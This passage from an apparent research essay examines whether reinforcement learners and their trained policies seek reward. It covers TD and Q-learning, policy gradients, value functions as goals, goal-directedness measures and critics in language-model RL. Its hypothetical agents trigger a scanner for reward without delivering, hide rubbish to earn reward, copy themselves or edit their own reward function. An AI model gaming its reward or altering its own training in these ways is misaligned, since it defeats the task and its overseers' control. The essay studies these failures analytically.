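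These losses also measure only how accurate the predictions are, while behaviour depends on how the robot uses them. A robot that chose its actions to keep its prediction errors small could stay at the depot forever, because it can predict a reward of zero exactly. If some customers refused their parcels at random, it would have a reason to avoid customers. A robot that instead takes the highest-valued action leaves the depot and delivers parcels.

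Kenton and colleagues discuss a modelling error of this kind, which Paul Christiano had pointed out to them. In one apparently reasonable diagram of an actor-critic system, only the critic is an agent, and its goal is accurate prediction. Standard methods for reading incentives from such diagrams then wrongly imply that the system has no incentive to influence the world or its reward. In fact, the critic's predictions guide the actor, and the two together steer towards reward. Representing the actor as an agent too removes the error.

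### Q-learning finds the best policy anyway

Tabular Q-learning has a goal even though it has no objective function. Its update is not the gradient of any function, but the algorithm converges to the optimal action values if it keeps trying every action. The policy that follows from those values achieves the highest possible expected reward.

The robot also adjusts when the world changes. Suppose it reaches a fork where the left road leads to a customer and a reward of 1, and the right road leads to a dead end and a reward of 0. After long training, its estimates are 1 and 0. If the customer moves to the right road and the step size stays at 0.1, the estimate for the right road becomes the higher one after seven more tries of each road, and the robot starts to prefer the right. Most people watching would say that the robot is looking for the customer.

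Expected reward is still not an objective for this learner, because the update does not follow its gradient. Expected reward can even fall during learning. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another is worth ½, and the robot currently estimates them at 0.3 and 0, so it prefers the better action. If the next nine samples all come from the worse action, the estimate for that action passes 0.3, and the robot switches to it until it corrects the estimate for the better one.

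Expected reward is still a good description of what the learner is for. Engineers choose a reward function to express a task, and they keep using algorithms such as Q-learning because these usually collect a lot of reward.

But this purpose belongs to the people who built the system, and the system may not achieve it. When states share estimates, or when the environment responds to the policy, a learner can settle on a policy that gets much less reward than the best one. We also can't infer from this purpose what a trained policy would do in a situation where its designers never measured the reward.

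### Does the trained policy seek reward?

Some AI safety researchers argue that trained agents usually do not seek reward. They define a reward seeker as an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward over completing the task if it could do only one.

Their argument starts from the REINFORCE update, which changes the parameters by αG∇log π(a|s), where G is the return. Reward scales the size of the step, and the update strengthens whatever computation led to the action. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at that moment mostly concern rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those. The robot has never pressed the button, so training has not strengthened any tendency to do so. If it later becomes able to predict the effects of its own training, it may avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to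 press buttons instead of collecting rubbish.

These researchers had in mind policy-gradient methods that do not plan, such as REINFORCE and PPO. TD learning changes the mechanism because, with a critic, the policy update is usually multiplied by an estimated advantage or a TD error. If the critic expects a return of 2 from an action and the action brings a return of 1, the update makes the action less likely even though it was rewarded.

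Q-learning is even further from the original setting. Its network estimates the future reward for each action and its policy takes the action with the highest estimate, so in a sense it does seek predicted reward. But if the robot has never pressed the button, its estimate for pressing it comes only from generalisation, and could be low even if pressing it would bring an enormous return.

Q-learning's convergence theorem does not settle the question, because it assumes that the learner keeps trying every action in every state. A learner that did so would discover the button, but a real robot cannot try everything, and some of the required actions, such as driving off a bridge, would end its training.

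Training selects policies for earning high reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that accompanies reward during training. If the target in every training maze is the only red object, a policy earns the same reward whether it seeks the target, red objects or reward itself.

Critics reply that reward and task rarely match exactly. If the person sometimes presses the button when the robot has only hidden the rubbish under a rug, a policy that aims at button presses can get slightly more reward than one that aims at clean rooms, and training tends to find such improvements. They add that, unlike an untrained robot, a language model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders, so it can consider from the start what a grader will reward, and further training may strengthen that tendency. At least one supporter of the original argument now accepts this possibility.

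High reward in training is therefore not enough to establish that a policy seeks reward. Hubinger and colleagues had already drawn a similar distinction in 2019. The argument does not depend on whether the update has an objective. REINFORCE has one in an ordinary environment, but what its trained policy seeks is as open a question as it is for TD.

### Goals in a value function

The situation is different for agents that imagine possible plans and use a learned value function to judge them, which Byrnes (2025) considers in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Such an agent does not use the reward function when judging plans. TD learning brings the values close to the rewards the agent has experienced, but the two can differ in unfamiliar situations.

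On this view, the value function holds the agent's goals. In *The technical alignment problem*, part of a series on brain-like AI, Byrnes defines "inner alignment" as agreement between the value an agent gives to a plan and the reward it would eventually get from carrying it out. The agent can assign value to abstract things. In the earlier essay *My AGI Threat Model*, the value function takes the concepts in the agent's world model as input, so even a step in a calculation has a value.

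Byrnes's main example is a person who avoids an addictive drug. Taking the drug would be rewarding, but the person judges the plan bad and never carries it out. Some people go further and change their own rewards, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant.

If learning continues after deployment, an agent that overvalues a plan will usually carry it out, get less reward than it predicted and lower its estimate. This correction comes too late for some plans, such as copying itself to another computer or editing its own reward function. The agent never corrects its estimates of plans it undervalues, because it avoids trying them.

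How much the value function matters also depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose it predicts the rewards for the next k steps and uses the value function only for the state it expects to reach after them. The score of a plan is then

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ)

With γ = 0.9, an error of 10 in V changes the score by 5.9 if k = 5, but by 0.05 if k = 50. An agent that predicted rewards accurately over a long horizon would be much closer to maximising reward itself.

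One can also object that values are beliefs about reward, not goals. A chess program gives a high value to positions in which it still has its queen, but it will sacrifice the queen if it finds that this wins. The two interpretations lead to different predictions for an agent that can foresee its own updates. Such an agent may avoid evidence that would change its values if they are goals, as the person avoids the drug, but it has no reason to do so if they are only estimates. The behavior of a simple Q-learner cannot show which interpretation is right, because a simple Q-learner does not predict its own updates.

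For this account, the values TD converges to matter more than whether it has an objective. In the earlier example with A1 and A2, an agent with TD's values correctly prefers state B to a guaranteed 0.8, while an agent trained on an objective, minimising the Bellman residual, wrongly takes the 0.8. If values are goals, the two agents have different goals even though their rewards are the same.

### Goals that depend only on behaviour

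It is also possible to ignore training altogether. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. They choose a utility function U, which scores outcomes, and consider policies that favour actions with higher expected utility but are otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, these have the form

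π_β(a|s) ∝ exp(β E[U | a, s])

where β sets how strongly the policy favours high utility. They find the β that best predicts the real policy, and measure how much better this prediction is than assuming that every action is equally likely.

For example, a mouse sees cheese on the left or the right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The average log-probability of its moves is −0.50 under the best prediction and −0.69 under random guessing, so its score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly.

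The score depends on the policy and the environment but not on the update rule, so the three robots with identical tables get identical scores. But the best-fitting goal doesn't have to be the reward function. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for a grid with one to four rewarded squares. As they added squares, the policies' scores for the true reward fell, because more policies could do well. The scores for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the policies went to the nearest rewarded squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares alone.

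The measure is also limited to the situations that the policy encounters, so two almost identical policies can score very differently if one early choice leads them to different states. The score depends on the choice of outcomes too. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little.

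Kenton and colleagues apply the adaptation test from the previous section to a thermostat. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat keeps operating as before, so it fails the test. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process, taken together, pass, as do a policy and its training. By this standard, a policy with fixed parameters would also pass on its own if it could read about a change in its environment and adjust its behaviour.

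*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises both behavioural measures and attempts to find goals inside a network. One of its examples is a study that trained classifiers on the activations of networks trained with sparse and dense losses, and treated sparsity as a sign of goal-directedness. That study, too, inferred the goal from the training loss. Behaviour may also reveal less about a system's goals as the system improves. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with the wrong goals may still behave well because good behaviour serves those goals.

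### Where the accounts make different predictions

Suppose the delivery robot gets a reward when a scanner registers a parcel, which in training happens only when the robot delivers one. After training, the robot finds a loose scanner that it could trigger repeatedly without delivering anything.

| Account | Frozen policy | Training continues |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward is what the learner is for | No prediction | Probably shifts to the scanner after trying it often enough |
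| The policy seeks reward | Triggers the scanner | Triggers the scanner |
| The policy seeks what accompanied reward | Keeps delivering | May avoid the scanner if it can foresee the effect |
| The value function holds the goals | Takes the plan with the highest value | The same, but rewards gradually correct the values |
| MacDermott and colleagues' measure | "Deliver" and "trigger the scanner" fit the training behaviour equally well, and the new behaviour separates them | The score changes with the policy |
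| Kenton and colleagues' test | The policy does not adapt, so it is not an agent by itself | The policy and its training adapt, so together they are an agent |

Several of these accounts are compatible because some describe the learner and others describe the trained policy or one of its parts. The accounts in the second and third rows directly conflict, and an experiment could decide between them by giving a frozen policy a choice between reward without delivery and delivery without reward. Researchers could test the fourth by replacing the value function and leaving the rest of the planner unchanged. Neither experiment requires knowing whether the training update was a gradient.

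### Which current systems use TD updates?

TD remains a standard way to train agents for games and control. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers DQN, the actor-critic method SAC, and MuZero, which plans with a learned model and learned values. Its running examples include drones and communication networks. The results on TD apply directly wherever such systems learn from bootstrapped targets, but a textbook is not evidence of how many products use these methods.

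Language models learn mostly by predicting text, using ordinary gradient descent on a loss. Developers then improve the model's answers with reinforcement learning, which updates the policy through policy gradients, with or without a critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method without a critic, samples several answers to the same prompt. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If one answer out of four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the others get about −0.6. GRPO computes these advantages without a value function, so it does not use bootstrapping.

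*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu et al., 2026) reports that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did well with GRPO. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2026) lists DeepSeek, Kimi and Xiaomi among the developers that use methods without critics. These published recipes are weak evidence about how other companies train closed models.

Policy-gradient methods may not follow an exact gradient even without a critic. Nota and Thomas proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2020) that the update that most discounted policy-gradient methods approximate is not the gradient of any function.

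Researchers are now returning to critics. Shen and colleagues trained them for models of up to 397 billion parameters, and their largest model averaged 87.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 85.1 for a modern version of GRPO. In more than 1,200 training runs, mostly on small control tasks, Wei and colleagues found that critics generally helped when each update used few samples. GRPO usually matched them with larger batches, though it needed more samples on longer and more complex tasks.

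A critic does not always learn by TD. Most of these methods compute advantages from a sum of TD errors,

δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 1 and γ = 1, the intermediate estimates in the sum of TD errors cancel, leaving the final reward minus the present estimate. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports that many implementations build the critic's target by adding this sum to the estimate of a frozen copy of the critic. The target therefore bootstraps if λ is below 1 and is the observed return if λ = 1.

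| Method | What the critic learns from | Where bootstrapping enters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No critic | Nowhere |
| Critic with λ = 1, policy with λ below 1 | Observed returns | Only the policy's advantages |
| Both with λ below 1 | Returns mixed with later estimates | The critic's targets and the policy's advantages |

Wei et al. and Shen et al. both train their critics with λ = 1. For a fixed policy, this is ordinary regression, which has an objective, so the results about TD's missing gradient do not apply. The policy update still uses the critic's later predictions. In Shen et al.'s setting, when the answer is long, the observed outcome has a weight of about 0.51 in the first token's advantage, and the critic's predictions supply the rest. Errors in these predictions can turn the average policy update away from the gradient of expected reward. Wei et al. point out that larger batches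 reduce the noise in the update but cannot remove the resulting error.

When λ is below 1, the TD results do apply to critics like the ones in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), which learn from TD(λ) targets. The exception for reversible chains does not cover them, because generating text only adds tokens. But the data come from the current or a recent policy, and λ is often close to 1, so the conditions are much milder than in Baird's counterexample.

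Even then, the critic is normally used only during training, and the language model writes its answers without it. Byrnes's account of goals in a value function does not describe such a model. He applies it to agents more like MuZero, and attributes the behaviour of today's language models mainly to their imitation of human text.
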